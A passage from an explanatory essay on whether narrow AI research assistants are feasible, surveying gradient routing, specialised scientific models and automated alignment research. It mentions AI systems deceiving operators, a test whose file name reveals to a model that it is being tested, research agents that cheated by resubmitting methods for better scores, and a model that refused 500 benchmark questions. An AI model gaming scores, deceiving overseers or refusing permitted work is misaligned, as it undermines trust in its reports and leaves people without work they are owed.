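Filtering depends on finding the unwanted text, and filters make mistakes. Gradient routing instead lets the model learn the subject but confines that knowledge to a part of the network that developers can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, tested an improved version on a model with 254 million parameters, trained on English Wikipedia. They wanted to remove the model's knowledge of biology, the subject of 3.7% of the text.

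The researchers reserved a small set of components in each layer for biology. When the model trained on an article labelled as biology, only the reserved components could change. They switched those components off for some of the other articles, so that the model learned to work without them. At the end of training, they set the reserved components to zero.

The resulting model knew less biology than models trained on filtered data that performed equally well on other subjects. Its general performance fell by as much as if it had been trained with 5% or 6% less computing power. To bring its biology back to the level of an ordinary model, Shilov and colleagues had to train it on 92 million tokens of biology, about two-thirds of all the biology in the original training data, so the model really had lost most of the subject. A model treated with a leading unlearning method needed only 13 million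 tokens to recover.

The method also worked well when some text was mislabelled. In another test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine the Spanish to the reserved components. Even when they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled, the finished model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million. Once the reserved components had begun to specialise in Spanish, most of what the model learned from unlabelled Spanish went there too. Larger models leaked less, although the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

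*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a similar method for an existing mixture-of-experts model. Developers set aside some experts for hazardous knowledge and train only those on hazardous text. They train the original experts on general text with the hazardous ones switched off, which should weaken the hazardous knowledge the original experts already contain. The parts of the model shared by all subjects stay frozen, so any hazardous knowledge stored there would remain.

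### Removing one subject is easier than keeping one

All the work on filtering and routing starts with a broad model and removes a small part of it, leaving a model that is still general-purpose. A narrow chemistry assistant would instead require keeping one subject and removing nearly everything else.

Even if a model loses little when one subject is removed from its training data, it may lose much more when all but one are removed. A model that has never read about medicine can still learn statistics from economics, but a model trained only on chemistry may see too little statistics to learn it at all. Shilov and colleagues found some support for this with one of their comparison filters. When they removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science along with biology, the model lost more of its biology knowledge than when they removed biology alone, but it also knew less about those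 neighbouring fields.

Still, removing medicine did no visible damage in mathematics or history. This rules out the most extreme claim for breadth, that every part of a model's knowledge supports every other part. It is not yet known how many subjects a developer can remove before research in the remaining one gets worse.

### Many skills or one procedure?

These experiments reflect a disagreement about what general ability consists of. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a general model may have learned many varied, separate skills, each suited to particular tasks. It should then be possible in principle to copy the skills for one field into a smaller model and get a strong specialist. The other possibility they describe is that the model's intelligence comes from a single unified algorithm, in which case it may be difficult to build a narrow system as strong as a general one.

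Some alignment researchers argue for the second possibility from the nature of research. Research keeps turning up things that behave differently from their parts, as a market does from a single trader or a ball from its atoms. To make progress, a researcher has to form a concept of the new thing, work out how it behaves and use the concept to plan the next step. She can't rely on what she already knows about the field, because the thing is new. Whatever procedure she uses for an unfamiliar object in mathematics should work equally well for an unfamiliar situation in politics.

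On this view, research ability cannot be confined to one field. A system with the procedure could in principle invent a way to deceive its operators as well as a new branch of mathematics. Without the procedure, a system can only rearrange familiar ideas, which would make it useless for serious research. Supporters think general intelligence has a threshold like a well-known one in computing, where a machine that meets certain simple conditions can run any program, given enough time and memory, and one that falls just short cannot.

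The best reply is that such a procedure may exist but would not make a system good at everything. Similarly, almost any computer can run any program in principle, but it plays chess well only if it has a good chess program. Programmers have had universal computers and general planning methods for decades, and combining the two did not produce strong general intelligence. People presumably share whatever general procedure humans have, yet a quantum physicist needs years of training, which does not also make her a surgeon. An assistant with the general procedure and detailed knowledge of chemistry alone could be excellent at chemistry but poor at most other things, and therefore narrow in capability.

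A narrow assistant might not stay narrow for long, however. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could use the missing information if someone supplied it with the question, for example through a search tool. A chemistry assistant that could reason well about anything it read might do passable work in virology with the right textbook. The reply is therefore better evidence that a narrow assistant is feasible than that it would be safe. A developer who wanted safety would also have to control what the assistant could read.

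Also, useful research probably does not always require new concepts. The robot scientist Adam made discoveries about yeast using only concepts its makers had given it. Defenders of the single procedure can answer that Adam worked on one fixed type of question, while an assistant for open-ended research has to deal with surprises. That is fair, but the disagreement is then about how often research in a given field needs a new concept. In some fields, developing new concepts may be a small part of the work, and people could do it themselves.

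Language models present a further difficulty for the single-procedure view. In 2023, some of its supporters thought that language models lacked the general procedure and relied instead on a very large set of learned skills. Newer models now help scientists with open-ended research. If these models still lack the procedure, a large set of skills is enough for at least some of that work, and a smaller set might be enough for one field. If they have the procedure, they learned it from training data, and nobody knows how broad that data had to be.

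The experiments don't settle whether a model uses a single procedure or separate parts. Separate skills can be spread across the same neurons, so entanglement in Llama doesn't establish that there is a single procedure. The filtering results favour separate parts, but the experiments mostly tested knowledge, such as the answers to medical exam questions. A model might store its facts about medicine and history separately and still use one procedure to reason about both. This seems more plausible than either extreme. If so, a specialist model would need the shared reasoning and the knowledge of its own field, but could do without most of the facts from other fields.

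### Needing breadth to learn and needing it to work

People who argue that narrow research AI is infeasible often conflate needing broad training to acquire research skills with needing broad abilities to use them. Only the second need would make a narrow assistant infeasible, because a developer can train a model broadly and then remove what the finished system doesn't use.

The parity networks needed examples of the simple tasks to learn the composite one, but they no longer needed those examples once they had learned it. If the explanation about layers is right, they still computed the small parities as steps towards the larger answer. Broad training may likewise teach some things that remain part of a skill and others that only help the model learn it. A developer could remove only the second kind without damaging the skill.

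This leaves three possibilities for any given field:

- **Narrow data is enough.** The developer trains on the field and its prerequisites from the start and never needs a general model.
- **Only the training has to be broad.** A narrow assistant is feasible, but someone has to train a general model first or borrow one.
- **The finished system has to be broad.** The abilities that a developer would remove are ones the research depends on, so a narrow assistant is infeasible.

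The pruned Python model and the separable experts fit the second possibility, since both began with broad training and lost little performance in one subject after large parts were removed. But the experiments tested Python prediction and exam questions, not research. Neither compared its result with a narrow model trained from scratch with the same amount of compute, so narrow data might have been enough there too.

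Distillation may be better than pruning for producing a truly narrow system, because a pruned model can retain abilities that nobody has thought to test, while a new network has only the abilities it gains in training. Rathi and Radford cite 2025 work by Lee and colleagues, who used unlearning to suppress unwanted abilities in a model and then trained a new network to imitate it. The new network could match the performance of one trained only on harmless data. To build a research assistant this way, a developer would use the general model as the teacher and choose which of its abilities to pass on.

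The cost of the second possibility is mostly the cost of the general model. If a leading model takes $500 million of computing power, confining one subject to removable components would add $30 million, assuming the same 6% increase as in the small Wikipedia model. Nobody has shown that the percentage would stay the same in a model thousands of times larger. Removing everything except chemistry, rather than a single subject, could also cost far more or lower the quality of the research.

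## How have specialised scientific models done where someone paid for them?

The experiments on parity, pruning and filtering used small networks and simple tests. Companies, governments and universities have also paid for specialised scientific models meant for real use. These models have done extremely well at predicting one kind of thing, such as the shape of a protein. They usually do worse than the best general-purpose models on questions that require reasoning in words, but the general-purpose models have nearly always been newer and had far more training.

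### Predicting one kind of thing

AlphaFold 2 takes a protein's amino acid sequence and predicts where each atom will be. It also uses the sequences of related proteins, because parts that touch tend to change together as species evolve. Google DeepMind trained it on roughly 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories had been filling for about 50 years. The organisers of a 2020 competition tested it on structures that laboratories had solved but not yet published. Jumper, Evans and colleagues reported in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021) that its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the runner-up. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. Training took about 11 days on 128 processor cores, which is far less computation than a leading language model needs.

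GNoME, also from Google DeepMind, predicts the energy of a possible crystal from its elements and their arrangement. A crystal should be stable if its energy is low compared with that of competing compounds. In *Scaling deep learning for materials discovery*, Merchant, Batzner and colleagues (2023) started with data on about 69,000 materials. They generated new candidates, for example by swapping elements in known crystals, and used the model to select the promising ones. They then checked these with a standard quantum-mechanical calculation and added the results to the training data. By the end, more than 80% of the selected crystals passed the check, up from less than 6% at the start. The project added 381,000 crystals to the list of those expected to be stable.

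Weather forecasting is a third success. GenCast, another Google DeepMind model, predicts a possible state of the atmosphere 12 hours ahead from its current state and its state 12 hours ago. It repeats this step to produce a 15-day forecast, and makes many such forecasts to show the range of possible weather. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) describes training GenCast on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2018 and testing it on the weather of 2019. GenCast beat the leading physics-based system, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, on 97.2% of 1,320 measures. The Centre has run its own trained model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025.

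In all three tasks, a computer can score answers without an expert. The tasks also give partial credit, unlike the parity task. Other people had already paid for most of the data. AlphaFold 2's low training cost leaves out the five decades of laboratory work that produced its data, and a developer in a field without such an archive would have to pay for similar work.

Scientists use specialised models a great deal. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, traced 1,629 large pretrained models through half a million papers that cited them. In biology and chemistry, scientists mostly used models made specifically for biology. Across all fields, nearly three-quarters of the models scientists adopted in 2024 had fewer than a billion parameters, while nearly three-quarters of the models released that year had at least a billion. The study misses any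 use that a paper doesn't cite, such as asking a chatbot for advice, so it probably undercounts the use of general assistants.

But a good prediction is only one step in research. The materials chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined GNoME's output in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Li argues more generally that a specialised model's prediction can support a candidate, but is not experimental proof of how the candidate works or what it can do.

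### Questions that call for reasoning

General models did better than specialised ones in the largest recent comparison. *Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions in chemistry, biology and materials science. The questions came from published papers and laboratory work, and most required a model to read evidence, such as a spectrum or a microscope image, and draw only the conclusions that the evidence supported. The 24 general-purpose models averaged 37.3%, compared with 25.0% for the four science-specialised models. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9%, while the best specialised one, Intern-S2, scored 32.8%.

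The four specialised models all belong to one family, Intern-S, because few specialised models can handle images. They also cover many sciences, so none is narrow in the sense that matters here. Their scores ranged from 16.3% to 32.8%, a wider spread than the gap between the specialised and general models' averages. Intern-S1 Pro, which has about a trillion parameters, came last of all 28 models, behind a newer Intern model with 35 billion. Intern-S2 beat eight of the general models, although one of these, Claude Opus 5.5, scored zero on 500 questions it refused to answer.

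Poor use of images explains some of the gap. When Han and colleagues removed the images, Gemini 4 Argon fell from 54.9% to 31.4%, but Intern-S1 Pro fell only from 16.3% to 15.6%. Intern-S1 Pro had gained almost nothing from the images, so its low score is weak evidence of how well it reasons about chemistry. The researchers also sorted the wrong answers by cause. For three of the four Intern models, about 40% of the errors came from relying on familiar science instead of the evidence in the picture, compared with a median of 21.5% for all the models. This could be a side effect of heavy training on scientific facts, but one family of models is not enough to tell.

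Nearly half the questions spanned more than one of the three sciences. Models averaged 32.0% on these and 38.6% on the rest, so the test rewards breadth that a chemistry assistant would not need. Most of the team work at Alibaba, which makes some of the general models they tested, but they acknowledge that the comparison does not separate the effect of specialisation from differences in size, training and settings.

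*SciTrust 2.0* (Herron, Yin and Wang, 2025) also found that three general models did better overall than four science-specialised ones in all four areas it tested: truthfulness, resistance to misleading inputs, safety and research ethics. But safety and ethics depend heavily on training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and developers can train narrow models to do that too. The study also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to write some of the questions and grade some of the answers, and another OpenAI model, o4-mini, did best on truthfulness and resistance to misleading inputs.

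The models compared were also very unequal. FORGE-L, a specialised model from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, had 25.6 billion parameters and was trained on 257 billion tokens of scientific articles. Llama 4 Scout, a general model, was trained on about 40 trillion tokens, more than 150 times as many. Two other specialised models, SciGLM and Darwin 1.5, had only 6 and 7 billion parameters.

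Astronomy allows a closer comparison because it has specialised models similar in size to general ones. *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 204 text-only problems from the American astronomy olympiad. Models had to write out their answers, and GPT-5 gave each answer full, half or no marks. The table shows the share of marks each model earned.

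| Model | Type | Share of marks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | general | 71% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | general | 65% |
| AstroSage 70B | astronomy | 33% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | general | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | general | 26% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | general | 12% |
| AstroSage 8B | astronomy | 10% |
| AstroLLaMA 3 8B | astronomy | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | general | 2% |

The best astronomy model scored less than half as much as GPT-5.5. But AstroSage 70B beat the nearest general model of its size, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, by 7 percentage points, which suggests its astronomy training helped. The results for smaller models are less encouraging. Lama and colleagues credit AstroSage 8B with a gain of 8 points, but they compared it with Llama 3.1 8B, apparently a version not trained to follow instructions. It would have scored 2 points below Llama 3 8B Instruct, and AstroLLaMA scored 4 points below that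 model.

AstroSage 70B only tied with GPT-OSS 20B, a general model less than a third of its size. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the same answers, AstroSage got 36% and GPT-OSS 20B got 49%. Several of the researchers had helped to build AstroSage, so they had little reason to make it look bad. They warn that the result isn't a definitive test of specialisation, because nobody has adapted the strongest current general models to astronomy. The models also differ in starting point, size, training data and training method, and some may have seen the public olympiad problems before.

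### Where small specialists win

*Reasoning4Sciences* (Ferdinan, Koptyra and colleagues, June 2026) is more favourable to specialised models. It reviewed reasoning models in 28 disciplines and found that small specialised models often beat much larger general ones. One example, RetroDFM-R, works backwards from a molecule to the reactions that could make it. Another, BioReason, predicts from DNA which biological pathways are involved. The review also mentions models for finance, farming and astronomy.

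Ferdinan and colleagues say specialised models do well because they don't use capacity for small talk or dozens of languages, and because developers can train them against definite facts, such as a database of chemical reactions. Both reasons are plausible, but Ferdinan and colleagues don't test them or combine the results of the studies they cite. The examples may also be unrepresentative, since a team has less to publish if its specialised model performs worse than a general one.

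The fairest test in this group comes from a study of scientific taste, *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026). In it, 6,749 scientists provided 25,139 sets of ratings of hypotheses that AI had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. The researchers then trained copies of one general model, Qwen3-14B, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. One copy learned from all the fields together, and the others learned from a single field each.

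The table shows how often the single-field model was right, followed by the pooled model. Guessing would give 50%.

| Field | Novelty | Feasibility | Chance of being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 69% / 63% | 62% / 57% | 67% / 64% |
| Social science | 64% / 63% | 62% / 62% | 67% / 64% |
| Medicine | 67% / 62% | 60% / 66% | 66% / 68% |
| Chemistry | 60% / 63% | 48% / 59% | 62% / 68% |

The biology model beat the pooled model on all three questions, even though it was trained on fewer ratings. The social science model also did better on all three, but the difference on feasibility was negligible. The chemistry model did worse on all three, and the medicine model did better only on novelty.

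Bao and colleagues think single-field models do better when they have enough data. This fits biology and chemistry, which supplied 68% and 3% of the papers in the study. It fits medicine less well. Medicine supplied 20% of the papers and social science 9%, yet the social science model did better against the pooled model than the medical model did. The explanation could still be right if far more social scientists than medical researchers replied to the survey.

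Unlike the others, this comparison holds the starting model and the main training settings equal. But every copy began with Qwen's broad training and kept most of what it had learned. The study shows that narrow fine-tuning can help with a narrow judgement, but it doesn't test whether a model could make that judgement without broad training.

### Why the results conflict

Ferdinan and colleagues list AstroSage 70B among the successful specialised models, but Lama and colleagues found that it scored less than half as many marks as GPT-5.5 on olympiad problems. Its developers had reported in earlier papers that it scored highest on tests of astronomical knowledge, most of which are multiple-choice, as Lama and colleagues note. The olympiad problems require a model to choose a physical law, carry out a calculation and keep the units consistent. Extra training on astronomy texts helps a model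 recall facts, but probably helps less with a long calculation.

The successful specialised models also tend to have tasks with checkable answers. Software can compare a proposed chemical reaction with known ones, so RetroDFM-R's developers could reward the model for valid answers. An interpretation of an unfamiliar experiment is much harder to score. The biology and chemistry results suggest that the data matters too.

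A model's age may matter most. Meta released Galactica, a model with 120 billion parameters trained on scientific papers, textbooks and reference works, in November 2022. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues reported in *Galactica* (2022) that it scored 68.2% on a test of equations, compared with 49.0% for the latest GPT-3. It also beat two large general models on a broad collection of tests that were mostly not about science. Meta withdrew the public demonstration after three days because the model produced convincing nonsense, including invented references, as general models of the time also did. Herron and colleagues later included Galactica among the four specialised models they compared with general models from 2025. Galactica did worse, which mainly shows how much language models had improved in between.

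Specialised models often start out behind for the same reason. Darwin 1.5, the materials science model in the same study, builds on LLaMA-7B, which came out in early 2023. A team spends months training an existing general model in one field, and by the time it publishes, newer general models are available. Their improvements can easily cancel out a small gain from specialisation.

### Mathematics: an early lead that general models closed

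In January 2024, Trinh, Wu and colleagues published *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, which described AlphaGeometry. The system combined a program that works out the consequences of a diagram with a small language model that suggests extra points and lines to draw. The language model was trained from scratch, using only 100 million computer-generated theorems and proofs. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems, nearly as many as an average gold medallist, while GPT-4, a leading general model at the time, solved none.

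Google DeepMind's AlphaProof covered more of mathematics. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step, and learns from the attempts that pass. Li points out that such checks provide much stronger evidence than a plausible argument. In July 2024, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 together solved four of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scoring one point short of a gold medal. Experts first had to translate the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days.

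A year later, general models did better without a translator. Google's Gemini Deep Think and an experimental reasoning model from OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad, in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. Google had given its model some additional training on mathematical solutions, so it was a little specialised. Harmonic reported that its specialised system, Aristotle, had also solved five, with proofs in Lean, so specialised systems matched the general models but no longer had a clear lead.

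General models have since gone well beyond school competitions. Tier 4 of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test consists of research-level problems. When it appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems and also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, meaning it had become too easy to be useful for comparing the best models.

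This is strong evidence that a general model can excel at a specialised subject, but weaker evidence against specialised models. FrontierMath problems require an answer, while a prover such as AlphaProof needs a formal statement to prove, so it is hard to compare provers with general models on that benchmark. Also, nobody has spent as much on a prover as OpenAI has on its general models.

The history also shows that a checkable target doesn't give specialists a lasting advantage. Developers of general models can train on checkable mathematics too, and they have more computing power. General models have not overtaken AlphaFold, perhaps because predicting the positions of thousands of atoms has less in common with the text that language models learn from. A general assistant can also run AlphaFold, so its developer has little reason to replace it.

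The provers depended partly on general models. A version of Gemini translated problems into Lean so that AlphaProof had enough to train on, and AlphaGeometry 2 used a language model based on Gemini. The original AlphaGeometry worked without a general model, but it only solved geometry problems.

### How many were serious attempts?

Most of these projects were not trying to build a narrow research assistant. The table sorts them by what they were.

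| Systems | What they are | Attempt at a narrow assistant? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, GNoME, GenCast | research tools | no |
| AlphaGeometry, AlphaProof, Aristotle | research tools | no |
| RetroDFM-R, BioReason | research tools | no |
| AstroSage, AstroLLaMA, Darwin 1.5, SciGLM | adapted specialists | no |
| Intern-S models | broad scientific models | no |
| FORGE-L | language model trained on articles from many sciences | no |
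| Galactica | language model trained on science | arguably |

Specialist models adapted from general-purpose ones are the hardest to classify, because their developers did want help with a particular science. Even if AstroSage had proved extremely useful to astronomers, it would not have been a narrow model.

Meta's Galactica comes closest to a fair test of narrow research AI. Meta had plenty of money and talent, trained the model on scientific material, and wanted it to help scientists organise and reason about what they know. But it covered all of science instead of one field. It also came too early, since no general model could do open-ended research in 2022 either. Galactica's failure to do it therefore can't be attributed to its narrower training.

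A few models have been trained on the text of a single field. Han and colleagues mention BioMedLM, which has 2.7 billion parameters and was trained only on biomedical text. MosaicML, which trained it with researchers at Stanford, put the computing cost at about $38,000, less than a ten-thousandth of the cost of a leading general model. BioMedLM was built to answer medical questions, and nobody would expect a model of that size to plan experiments.

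By a strict count, none of the known systems was a serious attempt at a narrow research assistant. A generous count would include one, Galactica. The robot scientist Adam doesn't change either count, because it succeeded at the small range of questions it was made for. The record of failures is therefore very little evidence that such assistants are infeasible.

The unequal spending also limits what we can conclude from the benchmarks that specialised models lost. Training compute is commonly estimated as six floating-point operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token. By that estimate, FORGE-L used about 4 × 10²² FLOP if it was trained on each article once, and Llama 4 Scout used about 100 times as much. The largest training runs have used more than 2,000 times as much as FORGE-L. Developers spent more on general models for commercial reasons, so the gap in spending does not by itself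 show that narrow training is inefficient.

AlphaGeometry beat GPT-4 with a small budget, which shows that narrow training can work for that task. If a specialised model loses with a hundredth of the general model's budget, the result shows only that it was uncompetitive at that level of funding. To learn more from a loss, someone would have to give a narrow model and a general one the same computing power and equally modern training, then test both on research in one field.

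## Does alignment research need more breadth than other sciences?

AlphaFold 2 had a large archive of known structures to learn from, and a computer could score its predictions. Alignment research has no such archive, and for much of it researchers have not agreed on how to score an answer. The success of specialised models in protein science and weather forecasting is therefore a poor guide to whether a narrow alignment assistant is feasible. Yet alignment is where many people most want a narrow assistant, because they want a system that can help make AI safe without being dangerous itself.

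### OpenAI's plan for "narrower" systems

OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022), by Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeffrey Wu, proposed building an AI system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than people can. They thought the system would need human-level ability only "in the relevant domains" and expected it to be easier to align than a general-purpose one. It wouldn't need unrestricted internet access, since many of the tasks involve only language or code.

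This supports narrow research AI less than it seems to. OpenAI planned to start from language models and saw it as an advantage that they come "preloaded" with knowledge of human values from reading the internet. It intended to build on future versions of WebGPT, InstructGPT and Codex, which it had made by adapting general language models, so the result would have been a specialist adapted from a general model. Leike and his co-authors evidently believed that alignment research doesn't require all-round human-level ability, but they never claimed that a model could learn to do it from alignment papers alone.

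They also warned that the least capable model able to help with alignment research might already be too dangerous if it were not properly aligned. If the work requires understanding how a model could deceive its trainers, writing code for training runs and predicting how people will react, a system with only those abilities could still do a lot of harm, even though it would lack most of what a general model knows. A narrow assistant might then be feasible but not much safer than a general one.

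Supporters of the plan accepted a related risk, that a system good at alignment research is probably close to one that speeds up AI development in general. Most daily work in experimental alignment research consists of training models, writing code and measuring results, as in other machine-learning research. Supporters argued that AI research was likely to be automated anyway. Critics replied that this did nothing to make the automation safe, and doubted that anyone could build an assistant that helped with alignment but not with AI research generally. If the critics are right, the narrowest useful assistant would cover machine learning as a whole. It could still be narrow in capability, since it might be very bad at law or medicine, but it would be able to speed up AI development, the ability that worries many safety funders most.

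By July 2023 OpenAI had broadened its aim to a trustworthy "human-level AI alignment researcher", according to the AXRP podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the automated researcher would come from "a bunch of incremental improvements to the existing models". He reported that Claude was already writing almost all of the research code and reading most of the transcripts. He didn't mention any failed attempt at a narrower system. The change of plan shows that general models had become good enough to be convenient, but it is hardly evidence that the earlier idea was infeasible.

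### A wide field with smaller jobs inside it

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who wrote a 2025 essay on automating alignment research, agrees that alignment research covers a wider and more dangerous range of topics than narrower sciences do, including human psychology, game theory and computer security. Some critics of OpenAI's plan went further and argued that aligning a powerful system requires good reasoning about human values, advanced engineering and opponents that adapt, and that an assistant able to help with all of these would already be close to a general intelligence.

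But one system does not have to cover a whole field. Biology ranges from ecology to biochemistry, and AlphaFold is useful even though it covers only a small part of that range. Alignment researchers specialise too, and someone who studies the inner workings of neural networks may know very little game theory. A developer could build several narrow systems and let people combine the results.

Combining the results may be the hard part, however. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new model isn't secretly pursuing its own goals. Together the papers are reassuring if they are independent, but they could all be wrong at once if they rely on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. Somebody has to notice the shared assumption, and a system that understood only one of the papers could not.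 People can still do this, at least while the number of papers is manageable.

Alignment research also differs from chemistry because it usually studies general-purpose models. A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot flatters its users has to recognise flattery in conversations about medicine, politics or a user's poetry. An assistant trained only on alignment papers might not understand the chatbot's answers. A chemistry assistant has no comparable need, and this is probably the best reason to think alignment research requires more breadth. Still, recognising flattery in a reply to a medical question takes much less medical knowledge than answering the question. A separate general-purpose model could also read the conversations and give the assistant scores to work from, though the project would then still depend on a general-purpose model.

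### What can check the work?

When a computer can check the answers, a system can learn from its own attempts, as AlphaProof did. Otherwise it has to learn mostly from human examples, and Carlsmith points out that alignment is a young field with few examples and few experts to give feedback. A developer must then hope that skills learned in other fields carry over to alignment, which makes broad training more attractive.

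Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as how rarely a model lies on a test. Normal science also needs interpretation, but experiments or proofs eventually expose many mistakes. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can evaluate claims only by thinking and arguing. Alignment research includes all three kinds. The last column of the table is a rough judgement.

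| Part of the work | Data to learn from | Available checks | Could a narrow system do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | huge amounts of public code | running the code, tests | yes |
| Formal proof | existing proofs and computer-generated ones | proof-checking software | yes |
| Running experiments | papers, code and the system's own results | benchmarks and repeat experiments | plausibly, if a good benchmark exists |
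| Choosing definitions | few good examples | later proofs and experiments, in part | uncertain |
| Judging conceptual arguments | few examples, on which experts disagree | thinking and arguing | hardest to support |

Even the coding involves some judgement. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for deceptive behaviour and puts the word "scheming" in the file's name, which could reveal to the model that it is being tested. The experiment would then be worthless, even though the code ran perfectly. An assistant that knew programming but little about how language models respond to clues might often make such mistakes.

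A proof checker can confirm, for example, that a theorem follows from a definition of honesty, but not that the definition captures what people mean by honesty. Finding good definitions can require wide knowledge of mathematics. Researchers developing one theory of how AI systems should handle uncertainty worked out much of the mathematics from scratch, and later learned that another branch of probability theory already contained it. An assistant that knew both subjects might have saved them this work. It would have needed breadth within mathematics, but could still have been narrow in the sense that matters here.

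Conceptual arguments are the hardest case. OpenAI's 2022 plan assumed that evaluating alignment research is much easier than producing it. Critics object that many more proposals look right than are right, so a system trained to satisfy reviewers will mostly learn to be persuasive. Defenders answer that the same objection would apply to proposals written by people, and that reviewers can use other AI systems to look for flaws.

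This problem affects general models too. Leike reported in January 2026 that his team, which was working with general models, had spent much of 2025 on hard tasks without clear criteria and had made little progress. A lack of checks is therefore a reason to expect slow progress from any system. It is a reason to favour general systems over narrow ones only if broad training improves a model's judgement on questions that nobody can score. It might, since a broadly trained model has seen good and bad arguments on many subjects.

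Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that current experimental work, without major conceptual advances, could produce AI that matches the best human alignment researchers. That AI could then help with the conceptual work. If he is right, a narrow assistant limited to code, proofs and experiments would be useful even if it could not help with philosophy.

### Tools that solve the wrong problem

Another possible reason for the lack of good alignment tools is that the people who try to build them don't know what researchers need. One alignment researcher compares them to founders who want to sell software to biologists but have never worked in a laboratory. He guesses that the founders' inexperience would cut the chance of a really useful product by a factor of about ten, even if they interviewed plenty of biologists.

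He describes several tools that would do little for his research. A program that suggests random ideas is no use to someone who already has too many. A coding assistant helps only a little, because coding an experiment takes him hours or days, while working out which experiment is worth running takes weeks or months. A theorem prover can show him that a definition won't let him prove what he wants, but not how close he is. A model trained to suggest definitions would be more relevant, but if its makers can't tell good definitions from bad ones, they will train it on bad ones. He advises tool-builders to do alignment research themselves first.

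He finds it plausible that search-like tools could double the rate of progress on the hard problems, and considers a gain of 5 to 10 times optimistic. The gain is limited because a person would still do the most important thinking. His estimate is for tools that assist a researcher, not for a system that could do whole projects alone.

If he is right, good tools could be missing even though they are feasible, affordable and profitable, only because too few people know what to build. A failed project by a team without that knowledge would then be weak evidence about feasibility, since it would probably have failed even if the tool were feasible. The argument also applies to tools built on general models. But a general assistant has an advantage, because an experienced researcher can ask it for whatever she needs, while the maker of a narrow tool has to guess her needs in advance.

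Leike disagrees about how researchers spend their time, saying that decisions that depend on research taste take up only a very small part of his team's time on alignment research. Both may be describing their own work accurately, since Leike's team trains and tests real models, while the other researcher works mainly on theory. If most alignment research resembles Leike's, a narrow engineering assistant could take over much of it. But as machines do more of the engineering, decisions about what to study will take up a larger share of the remaining work.

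### Two tests of general models

The most encouraging evidence on automated alignment research comes from a study at Anthropic. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten known problems in smaller models, including deception, flattery and bias. Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of the literature, proposed a training method, wrote the code and trained the smaller model for about 30 minutes. It then received scores on three to five benchmarks and tried again. The agents could see one another's results but not the test questions, and a method didn't count if it significantly reduced the model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

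For all ten problems, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark that the agents had not been optimizing for. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and they covered seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

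The contest favored the agents. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, some of which will have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues also caught 39 cases of cheating among the agents' 1,601 methods. In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a better score. They limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or automated audits can measure.

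The work seems to have drawn on a fairly small body of knowledge. On flattery, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers. In a separate run on the same problem, removing internet access made no detectable difference, which fits OpenAI's expectation in 2022. Removing the literature survey lowered the score from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each of these comparisons rests on a single run. An assistant that knew a lot about training methods and had a good survey to read might therefore do well at this kind of research. But the agents also had to understand what flattery is, which they had learned from broad training.

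In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the same model a task with no score to improve. They used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, which is close to alignment. The other was about detecting when new data in a table differs from the data a model is used to. The agents had six days, $3,000 to run the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers graded the results.

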